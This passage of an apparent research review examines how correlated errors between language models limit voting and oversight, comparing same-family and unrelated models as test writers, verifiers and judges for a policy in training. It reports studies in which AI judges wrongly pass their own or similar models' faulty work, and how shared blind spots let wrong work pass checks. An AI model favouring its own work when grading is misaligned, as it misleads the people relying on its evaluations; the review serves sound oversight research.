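Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of voting among good programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula gives a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. If most of the programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely, just as adding tests does when an author's margin is negative.

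Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow two development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. The table pairs method A, fixed at 0.02 and 0.50, with five possible versions of method B.

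| Method B | Failure rate on A's easy half | Failure rate on A's hard half | Average | Both fail | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 0.068 |
| Equally good everywhere | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Opposite of A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| Weaker, but better where A is bad | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.103 | 0.091 |
| Weaker everywhere | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.153 | 0.117 |

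Both of the weaker methods are more independent of A than a second program made by method A would be. They fail together with A 13% and 31% more often than chance predicts, compared with 85% for two programs made by A. But only the one that does better on A's hard inputs reduces joint failures. In this example, B's failure rate on those inputs counts 25 times as much toward joint failures as its failure rate on the easy ones. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers that a second method can be very different from the first and still be so unreliable that the pair does worse than two programs made by the better method.

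Negative covariance seems to be rare. According to the same review, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the reviewers consider that experiment rather contrived. Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that most models of this kind also assume the teams work in strict isolation. Language models that learned from overlapping text, or from each other's output, don't meet that condition.

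### Coding agents repeat the pattern

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running a total of 23 models. Each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

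The ratio of 3.7 understates how tightly the failures cluster. An input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which fifteen fail, and roughly three-quarters of the 115 coincidences expected by chance involve a single poor program that failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, about three coincidences would be expected by chance, but there were 419.

Pairs of programs written with different tools shared failures somewhat less often than pairs written with the same tool. Ron and colleagues compared failures pair by pair, leaving out pairs in which either program never failed. Of the 52 remaining pairs from the same tool, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. The share of pairs with no positive correlation was 12% for the same tool and 32% for different tools. The tools don't correspond exactly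 to model families. OpenCode ran some of Google's Gemma models as well as Alibaba's Qwen models, so a few pairs from different tools may involve two Google models.

None of the Codex programs included in the experiment failed on any input. On this task, competence alone was therefore enough to keep them from making the same mistakes as other programs, whatever their family.

Ambiguous wording explains little of the overlap, although the paper's abstract attributes many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program wrongly reports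 that they don't fit. Clearer wording would probably not have prevented this geometry mistake. Ron and colleagues did trace the failures on two other conditions to ambiguity, because the text doesn't specify which of two angles a program should compare with a threshold.

Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, largely because the other two programs in a trio could outvote the one very poor program. The worst trio still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

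These results come from one specification, with one attempt per combination of tool, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, with twelve models, 224 contest problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and measured how much the failures of the remaining programs overlapped.

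Their overlap statistic compares two programs on the same T tests. If program i fails F_i of them, program j fails F_j and the failures fall at random, the expected number of shared failures is E = F_i·F_j/T. With O as the number they actually share, the statistic is

Z = (O − E)/√V, where V = F_i·F_j·(T − F_i)·(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))

Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Z is 3 if they fail the same three tests and about −1.3 if they share no failures. Because the formula takes each program's number of failures as given, two bad programs don't count as correlated merely because both fail often.

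The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise comes from the number of tests, because the highest possible Z is 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with twenty, which is roughly how many unusual-input tests a typical problem had.

The statistic can't separate shared misunderstandings from shared difficulty. It assumes all tests are equally hard, so a test that nearly every model fails raises Z, as Eckhardt and Lee describe. Comparing pairs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative, because hard tests affect both. On ordinary tests, the difference was only 0.36. Individual pairings varied much more, from 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.40 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with DeepSeek-Coder-V2.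 Both pairings combine models from different companies, so a developer who wants independence has to choose carefully even among unrelated models.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the overlap in failures reduces the benefit of voting among programs. They divided a vote's improvement over its average member by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. With programs from at least two models, the figure was 44% for both sizes. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, compared with 97% for its votes with GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest pairing.

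Failure counts can also hide shared mistakes. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand and often found one cause behind different patterns of failure. On one problem about a grid of values, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. The twelve models are weak by current standards, and these effects may differ in size for newer ones.

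### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

If a test expects a wrong answer, incorrect work passes only by giving that same answer. The experiments with programs mostly concern how often programs fail on the same inputs, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models give the same wrong answer.

The study uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models). When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

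A shared developer increased this agreement only a little. The researchers estimate that two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong on Helm, and 40% on Hugging Face. A shared developer adds 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture adds another 8. Company names also don't reliably show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

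When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rises by about 13.5 points on Helm, six times the effect of a shared developer, and by 5 points on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues, using another measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing an author model that is both strong and unrelated may therefore not avoid the trade-off, because a strong policy may share more of its errors with that author than with a weak one.

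Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, and both results may be right. In code, a stronger model avoids the simple bugs that weaker ones share, so its remaining failures are more distinctive. The multiple-choice questions that strong models still miss may be those with one especially tempting wrong option. Some may also have a wrong official answer, so two models that both answer correctly would be counted as making the same error. Neither result shows how much the errors of two strong models overlap when one writes the program and the other writes the tests.

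### How much a change of family buys

The results give a rough estimate of how far changing the model, tool or developer moves a pair's errors towards independence. In the last column of the table, 0% means the change made no difference and 100% means it made the errors fully independent.

| Source | What it measures | Related | Less related | If independent | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
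| Ron and colleagues | Failing pairs with identical failures, from the same tool or different tools | 65% | 55% | About 0% | 16% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from three-way votes, with one model or several | 27% | 44% | 100% | 23% |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer, with developer and architecture both shared or both different | 54% | 40% | 13% | 34% |
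| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Helm | Same wrong answer, from the same developer or different developers | 62% | 60% | 33% | 8% |

The measures differ too much to average meaningfully, but in each case the change closed only about a tenth to a third of the gap. The voting figures may overstate how much a new family adds, because they compare several models with repeated samples from one model, whereas an author from the policy's own family is usually a different model from the policy.

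These results suggest that the invented figures behind the tie between the two authors favored the unrelated author too much. If wrong work passes 40% of the unrelated author's wrong tests, only a third less than with the same-family author, the unrelated author's margin drops from 0.39 to 0.30, and the same-family author gives the better reward. The unrelated author would need to write correct tests 79% of the time, instead of 70%, to restore the tie. It can therefore be only 11 percentage points less accurate than the same-family author and still match its reward, down from 20.

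Some pairs of unrelated models do much better than average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain from voting with three programs and 69% with five. A developer who can identify such a pair has a stronger case for having an unrelated model write the success criteria than one who knows only that the models come from different companies.

### From the same job to different jobs

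A policy and a criterion author do different jobs, so their errors may overlap less or more than those of two programmers. The booking agent has to write a rule that handles every possible cancellation, while the criterion author has to work out the right answer for a few particular ones, which can be easier. For example, a model that would use the wrong circle in a program might still correctly calculate that three points almost in a line, ten units from end to end, fit inside a circle of radius six, so its expected result as a criterion author would be right.

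To catch a mistake, the model writing the success criteria has to think of an input that triggers it. The worst trio of agent programs, in which at least two shared a mistake, failed on only 419 of a million random inputs, so a few ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. A model with the same blind spot has no reason to look for such an input.

A closer fit to this situation is the model that Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, developed for procedures that look for bugs, such as testing and code analysis. It replaces inputs with possible faults. If p_i is the chance that a program contains fault i, and θ(i) is the chance that a procedure misses it, the expected number of faults that remain is

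Σᵢ p_i · θ(i)

The same sum describes a policy and an author if p_i is how often the policy's work contains fault i and θ(i) is how often the author's tests miss that fault. The result depends on whether the author tends to miss the faults that the policy tends to make.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 10% of the agent's services have the calendar-day bug and 2% mishandle time zones. The same-family author's tests miss the calendar-day bug 90% of the time and the time-zone bug 10% of the time. The unrelated author's tests miss them 40% and 80% of the time. The unrelated author lets through fewer bugs, about 5.6 per hundred services compared with 9.2, because it is better at catching the bug the agent makes more often. This is true even though its average miss rate across the two bugs is higher, at 60% compared with 50%.

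The sum counts only missed faults, so a developer would still have to measure how often each author's tests reject correct work. The developer can estimate both quantities by collecting correct and faulty work from the policy, sorting the faults by cause, and running each author's tests on all of it. Comparing programs written by the two models can suggest which authors to try, but it can't replace this measurement because it doesn't show which cases an author chooses to test.

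## Tests of related and unrelated checkers

Counting how often two models fail on the same job doesn't show what happens when one of them checks the other. A direct test would have models of different strengths and families write criteria for the same policy's tasks, then train a copy of that policy on each set. Existing experiments do parts of this. In one, models write tests for each other's code, and in most of the others, models judge finished work.

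### Tests written for other models' code

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues studied language models as criterion authors by having them write property-based tests. These tests state a condition that every output must satisfy, rather than the expected output for particular inputs. Software then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the condition. For the booking service, a property might be that two customers who give the same notice get the same decision. The agent's calendar-day service breaks it, because 13 hours' notice gets a refund only if midnight falls within those hours. The author can write this property without working out whether 13 hours is enough. But an author that shares the agent's misreading has no reason to write it, since on that reading equal notice can lead to different decisions.

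Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs to solve short Python problems from two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval. Of the programs that passed the benchmarks' unit tests, 2.8 to 15.3% violated a property written by a model. On MBPP+, 3.6 to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a private test suite still violated such a property.

These rates would mislead if models wrote properties that suited their own code. Holloway and colleagues therefore ran a round robin, with different models writing the properties, and found that self-bias did not explain the rates. This is evidence against a large penalty for using related models to write the code and the properties, at least on short problems with fairly clear specifications. But a failure rate is an imprecise measure of how well a model writes properties, because it counts wrong properties as well as bugs caught. Some of the properties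 were certainly good, since a manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed genuine bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. The round robin doesn't settle whether a weak unrelated model would have done better than a strong related one.

### A weaker reviewer from another developer

The experiment closest to that trade-off tested reviewers of finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 and three unrelated models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each listed the errors it found, and a program matched the lists to the planted errors.

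Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low. The table gives precision and recall for reviewers that saw only the finished work. The last column gives F1 for reviewers that also saw the original request.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1, work only | F1, work and request |
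|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the unrelated reviewers differed significantly from the new Claude session that saw only the work, but 30 items are too few to show that they were equally good. Without the request, the lightweight reviewer, Flash, had an F1 of 27.0%, 1.6 points below Claude's 28.6%. With the request, Flash's F1 was 24.0%, level with Claude's. So in this experiment, a weaker unrelated reviewer roughly matched the model that had produced the work but didn't beat it.

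Flash's findings included a smaller share of false alarms than the other model's, but Flash missed more of the errors. If its reviews decided a reward, those missed errors would become false passes.

The ranking of reviewers reversed between code and documents, which the averages over all 30 items don't show. On code, the new Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4% without the request. On the tutorials, every unrelated reviewer, including Flash, scored between 30.1 and 42.1%, while Claude scored between 17.4 and 24.5% in every setup. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a weaker unrelated model outperforming the original one, but it rests on ten tutorials and Song gives no margins of error. Song conjectures that Claude's knowledge of programming helps it review its code, whereas a different model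 brings different expectations about whether a document is complete and consistent. Writing criteria for a coding agent requires both skills, because the model has to understand a prose specification before it can write tests in code.

Song attributed 187 of the unrelated reviewers' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In 136 of those cases, the reviewer said that a feature or tool connected with Claude didn't exist. A criterion author with such a gap might write a test that forbids a valid command. Song sorted the alarms by keyword and did not check the result by hand. Some of the false alarms may also be real faults that nobody planted, since the program counts any finding that doesn't match a planted fault as false.

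Combining reviewers helped more than replacing one with another. Two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). Those figures come from one of the better runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7% and Claude pairs 30.0 to 42.7%. The gain may come as much from GPT-5.4's skill as from its independence. On the 29 items with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be chance. The two models' misses were also not independent. In the run that found 85 errors, both models missed the same 65, more than the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

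The experiment has several weaknesses. Song worked alone. He or she used one model for each level of capability and compared Gemini 2.5 models with the newer GPT-5.4, so the effect of a reviewer's skill can't be separated from that of its model family. The records of the Claude reviews lack the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run whose findings appeared almost word for word in the script that wrote the files. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.

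The planted errors matter most when choosing who writes the criteria, because Claude inserted them on purpose and they don't reflect its own misunderstandings. The booking agent would probably overlook its calendar-day mistake in a new session too, but it might easily spot a deliberately altered number. Song's experiment therefore probably understates the advantage of an unrelated reviewer.

### Verifiers that choose among answers

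Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used mistakes the models made themselves. They tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, reasons step by step and decides whether the answer is correct. The verifier has no reference answer or written criteria, so its task is judging.

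They measured how much a verifier helps when the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the verifier's precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. Verifier gain is the improvement this brings:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Precision is then at / (at + (1 − a)f), and the gain can be rewritten as

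gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f)

The difference t − f is the same as an author's margin, so a verifier with a positive margin always has a positive gain. The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so if two verifiers have the same margin, the stricter one has the larger gain. For example, suppose two verifiers had the same pass rates as the two authors that tied at a margin of 0.39, and the solver were right half the time. The same-family verifier, which would accept 90% of correct work and 51% of wrong work, would gain 13.8 points. The unrelated one, which would accept 70% and 31%, would gain 19.3. Verifier gain doesn't penalize rejecting correct work, because the solver can always try again, but a policy in training loses those successes.

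Lu and colleagues tested the measure with 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers, running up to ten attempts per question, and it predicted the actual improvement well. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked those of other models in their family, and most when they checked those of other families. Better solvers were also better verifiers of unrelated models, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Additional training in reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models as solvers by 35.4% on average and made them much better at checking other families, but reduced the gains from checking within their own family.

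One reason may be that newer models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after a model checks itself are ones it couldn't recognize, and a closely related model may not recognize them either. Current agents also test their work before submitting it, so they probably resemble the newer models in this respect.

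Verifiers from other families accepted wrong answers more often and produced smaller gains when their written solutions were more similar to those of the model they checked. The researchers used a separate language model to measure how close the solutions were in meaning. Within families, verifiers also accepted wrong answers more often as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a strong trend.

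Many of these models are more closely related than their family labels suggest. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although both come from the same developer. Their four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. So 17 of the 21 models in the main comparison descend from Qwen, and the other four are Llama models. In the similarity analysis of 12 models, half of the 108 cross-family pairs join two Qwen descendants. If sharing a lineage makes verifiers more lenient, comparisons based on these labels understate the effect.

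A different problem could exaggerate the advantage of checking other families, because some of it could come from differences between the solvers rather than from independence. Lu and colleagues hold the verifier fixed and change the solver, whereas a developer has a fixed policy and chooses the checker. A Qwen3 model checks strong solvers in its own family but many weaker ones in other families, and weaker solvers leave more room for improvement. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 25 points for a solver that is right half the time, but by only 6.4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Weaker solvers' mistakes may also be easier to spot.

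The 144 pairs include small unrelated verifiers and larger related ones checking the same solver, but the published results pool them and don't compare the two. The averages suggest that a small unrelated verifier would help little, since the gain from checking a solver from another family grew with the verifier's ability.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, report a few results for a fixed answering model with different checkers. The checker assigns a probability to each word of an answer rather than giving a verdict, and low probabilities suggest an error. The table shows how well this worked on answers by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each figure is the chance that the checker rates the words of a random wrong answer as less probable than those of a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

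| Questions | Checked by Llama 3 8B (related) | Checked by Qwen2.5 7B (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.817 | 0.786 |
| Trivia without supporting text (TriviaQA) | 0.938 | 0.738 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.653 | 0.652 |

The related checker did at least as well as the unrelated one in every comparison. By itself, it answered 67% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 59% for Qwen. On mathematics it answered only 61% correctly, compared with 90% for Qwen, but still matched Qwen as a checker. Gorbett and Jana attribute their method's success on MMLU to differences between model architectures, because its quality there did not depend on how much better the checker was than the answering model. The fixed-model comparisons don't support a general advantage for unrelated checkers. But their answering model is very weak, and a larger model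 from the same family presumably avoids many of its errors. A policy close in ability to the same-family model that writes its criteria would share more mistakes with it.

### Favouritism and shared beliefs

A judge may accept a related model's wrong answer because it favors the answer's style or because it makes the same error. Only the second cause can affect a model that writes the criteria before any attempt exists. Results on judges therefore apply to criterion writers only to the extent that shared errors explain those results.

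*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that can read images on questions about medical images from five datasets. The models then judged their own and one another's wrong answers, each in a fresh context with the answering model's name hidden. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for the fact that some models accept almost anything and some models' errors are especially convincing, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

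Hiding a model's name does not hide its style, but another test removed the answer altogether. Jin and colleagues had a model retry questions it had answered wrongly, without seeing its first attempt. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. The error propagation that Konstantinou and colleagues studied can't be the cause, because the model saw no faulty work. It misread the image the same way both times. A criterion author that works out an expected result in advance is in much the same position.

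These models are small, at around 4 to 8 billion parameters, and reading a scan has little in common with writing a refund test. The comparison also sets each model against all the others, including related ones, since two of the six (Gemma 4 and MedGemma) come from Google. It therefore measures the harm from a model checking itself, which should be greater than the harm from a related model checking it.

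Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replaced the family label with a measure of how similarly two models behave. The measure compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 74% of the questions, κ is 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it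 also reflects the models' confidence.

Nine judges then assessed free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge's scores put the two models in the wrong order.

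This ranking error can arise without favouritism, because a judge that solves each question itself and compares results will accept any mistake it would have made. The study doesn't separate this effect from a preference for familiar prose, but it shows that the harm extends beyond the judge's own family to any model with similar errors. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

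Giving the judge explicit criteria does not eliminate self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models apply fixed criteria, which the models had not written, one at a time. For code, the criteria were 5,685 hidden unit tests, and the evaluator read each program and judged whether it met each one. For tests that programs had failed, the researchers calculated how often each evaluator wrongly marked them as passed, then divided the rate for the evaluator's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

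| Evaluator | Correct verdicts on code | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 5.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 |

All four models with more than 90% correct verdicts showed clear self-preference on code, while the less accurate ones varied. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and dropped to zero only in the easiest. GPT-5's few failures may have been harder to spot than other models' failures, but that probably doesn't fully explain its self-preference. Results were similar for models related to the evaluator.

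GPT-5 can still be the better choice for checking its own work despite a high ratio. If it wrongly passed 1% of the tests that other models' programs had failed, it would wrongly pass about 20% of those its own programs had failed. An impartial evaluator that wrongly passed 30% of failed tests would be worse, even for GPT-5's programs. The ratio measures how much an evaluator's errors depend on who wrote the work, so the developer also needs to know the error rate.

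For coding agents, a simpler remedy is to run the tests. A test gives the same result for the same code whichever model wrote it, so any remaining effect of model family has to come from the test author's choice of tests and expected results. A rubric for prose can't be run this way, so the grader can still introduce bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points out of 100 too high relative to its usual strictness. Two Llama models rated their own answers less generously than those of unrelated models, so a developer can't assume that every family favours itself.

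Judges from different developers can also share a preference for text written by models in general. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge underestimated the correctness of code written by people, and that judges tended to overestimate the correctness of code written by models. An unrelated judge could therefore still overrate the policy's work.

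### What happens when the policy trains on the result

Goel and colleagues also tested what happens when models learn from other models' answers. A small supervisor with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled questions, and a student with 7 to 9 billion parameters trained to reproduce the labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the students' average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, from 75.1% to 82.5%. Students improved more when their errors were less similar to the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Accounting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student reduced the correlation to −0.35, which suggests that dissimilarity helped but explained less of the improvement than the raw correlation implies.

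The supervisors were smaller than the students, but they had already trained on correct answers for each task and were on average 4.1 points more accurate at the start. The experiment therefore shows that a supervisor's different knowledge is useful when the supervisor is also competent at the task. It doesn't support choosing an unrelated author that is less competent, because it doesn't show that independence can make up for incompetence.

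The results on wrong labels are more encouraging. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got wrong but that a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels still answered 71.9% of these correctly, which means many of the supervisor's errors did not spread to them. The training method helped because it let a confident student partly override its labels, which a pass-or-fail reward does not allow.

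The closest evidence from reinforcement learning, by contrast, favors related checkers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models, which learn from examples of better and worse answers to give any answer a numerical score, but do not write criteria. It used 17 of them to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3, and measured the policy's average score on nine tasks. The score started at 54.1. Reward models built on the Tulu line raised it to around 60, and their accuracy made little difference above a modest level. Reward models built on another line, Llama 3.1 Instruct, often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they were among the most accurate. These reward models were still related to the policy, because Tulu 3 and the Llama 3.1 Instruct model of the same size were built from the same base model.

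The difference appeared only in training. When the researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 finished answers, accuracy predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87), and the unrelated reward models did well too. A checker that chooses well among finished answers can therefore still be a poor source of reward, so Lu and colleagues' results may not apply to training.

Criteria may be less vulnerable to this problem. A reward model scores any text, but its scores are probably least reliable for text unlike its training data, and the policy produces more such text as it changes. Consistent with this explanation, mismatched training examples also lowered results in *RewardBench 2*. A unit test, by contrast, returns the same result for the same program whichever model wrote the program. A rubric that a model applies to prose falls between the two.

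None of these experiments varies a criterion author's strength and family separately and then trains a policy on the criteria. A small experiment that did so would need two policies from different families, and a strong and a weak author from each family. Each author would then be related to one policy and unrelated to the other, so differences in the authors' competence could not be mistaken for an effect of family. For each policy, the developer could also compare training on the weak unrelated author's criteria with training on the strong related author's, and measure the results with tests that neither author wrote.

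## How task difficulty changes the answer

The two authors in the invented example tied at a margin of 0.39 because the same-family author wrote correct tests 90% of the time and the unrelated author 70%. Tasks that are harder to write tests for would lower both figures, probably by different amounts. These may not be the tasks the policy finds hardest, because a model that can do a task easily may still write bad tests for it.

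### Solving, checking and stating requirements in advance

A task can be hard to solve, hard to check, or hard to specify. Solving the booking task means writing a refund rule that works for every cancellation. Checking it means deciding whether a finished service is correct. Specifying it, which is the criterion author's job, means stating, before seeing any service, what a correct one must do. Sudoku, one of the tasks Lu and colleagues gave their verifiers, is hard to solve but easy to check and to specify.

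Conversely, a model can solve a problem but fail to specify what counts as a correct solution. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. Each specification had to define in logic which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers ran the specifications on the contests' official tests and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. They counted a specification as right only if every verdict was right. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 245 problems. The researchers could test its ability to solve 187 of these, and it solved 153 (82%).

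In one problem, a program must split a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. The program can pair consecutive numbers, which never share such a factor, but a specification has to recognize every acceptable pairing. Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

Part of the difficulty lay in the specification language, as 54 of Codex's 245 wrong specifications did not compile. When Agarwal and colleagues had Codex judge its specifications that did compile, it caught 142 of the 191 wrong ones and accepted 310 of the 336 right ones, so it could recognize most of its own mistakes.

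*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests current models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on engineering problems about the forces in trusses, and finds that the best solvers are not necessarily the most reliable judges of students' work. A developer therefore can't use scores on problem-solving benchmarks to rank models for writing success criteria.

### The tie at four levels of difficulty

The table varies only p_u, the share of an author's tests that are correct. The chance that wrong work passes a correct test and the chance that it passes an incorrect one are the same as in the tied case. The last column shows how accurate the unrelated author must be to match the same-family author.

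| Tasks | Same-family p_u | Unrelated p_u | Same-family margin | Unrelated margin | Unrelated p_u needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| As in the tie | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The ranking of the two test authors reverses twice as task difficulty changes. On easy tasks, hardly any tests are wrong, so the ranking depends on how much wrong work the correct tests catch. The unrelated author ranks first because its correct tests catch 60% of wrong work, compared with 50% for the other author's.

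Between the point where the two authors tie and the hard tasks, the unrelated author's accuracy falls by 40 points and the same-family author's by only 20. Each lost point reduces the same-family author's margin more (by 0.011, against 0.007), but the unrelated author loses twice as many points, so it falls behind.

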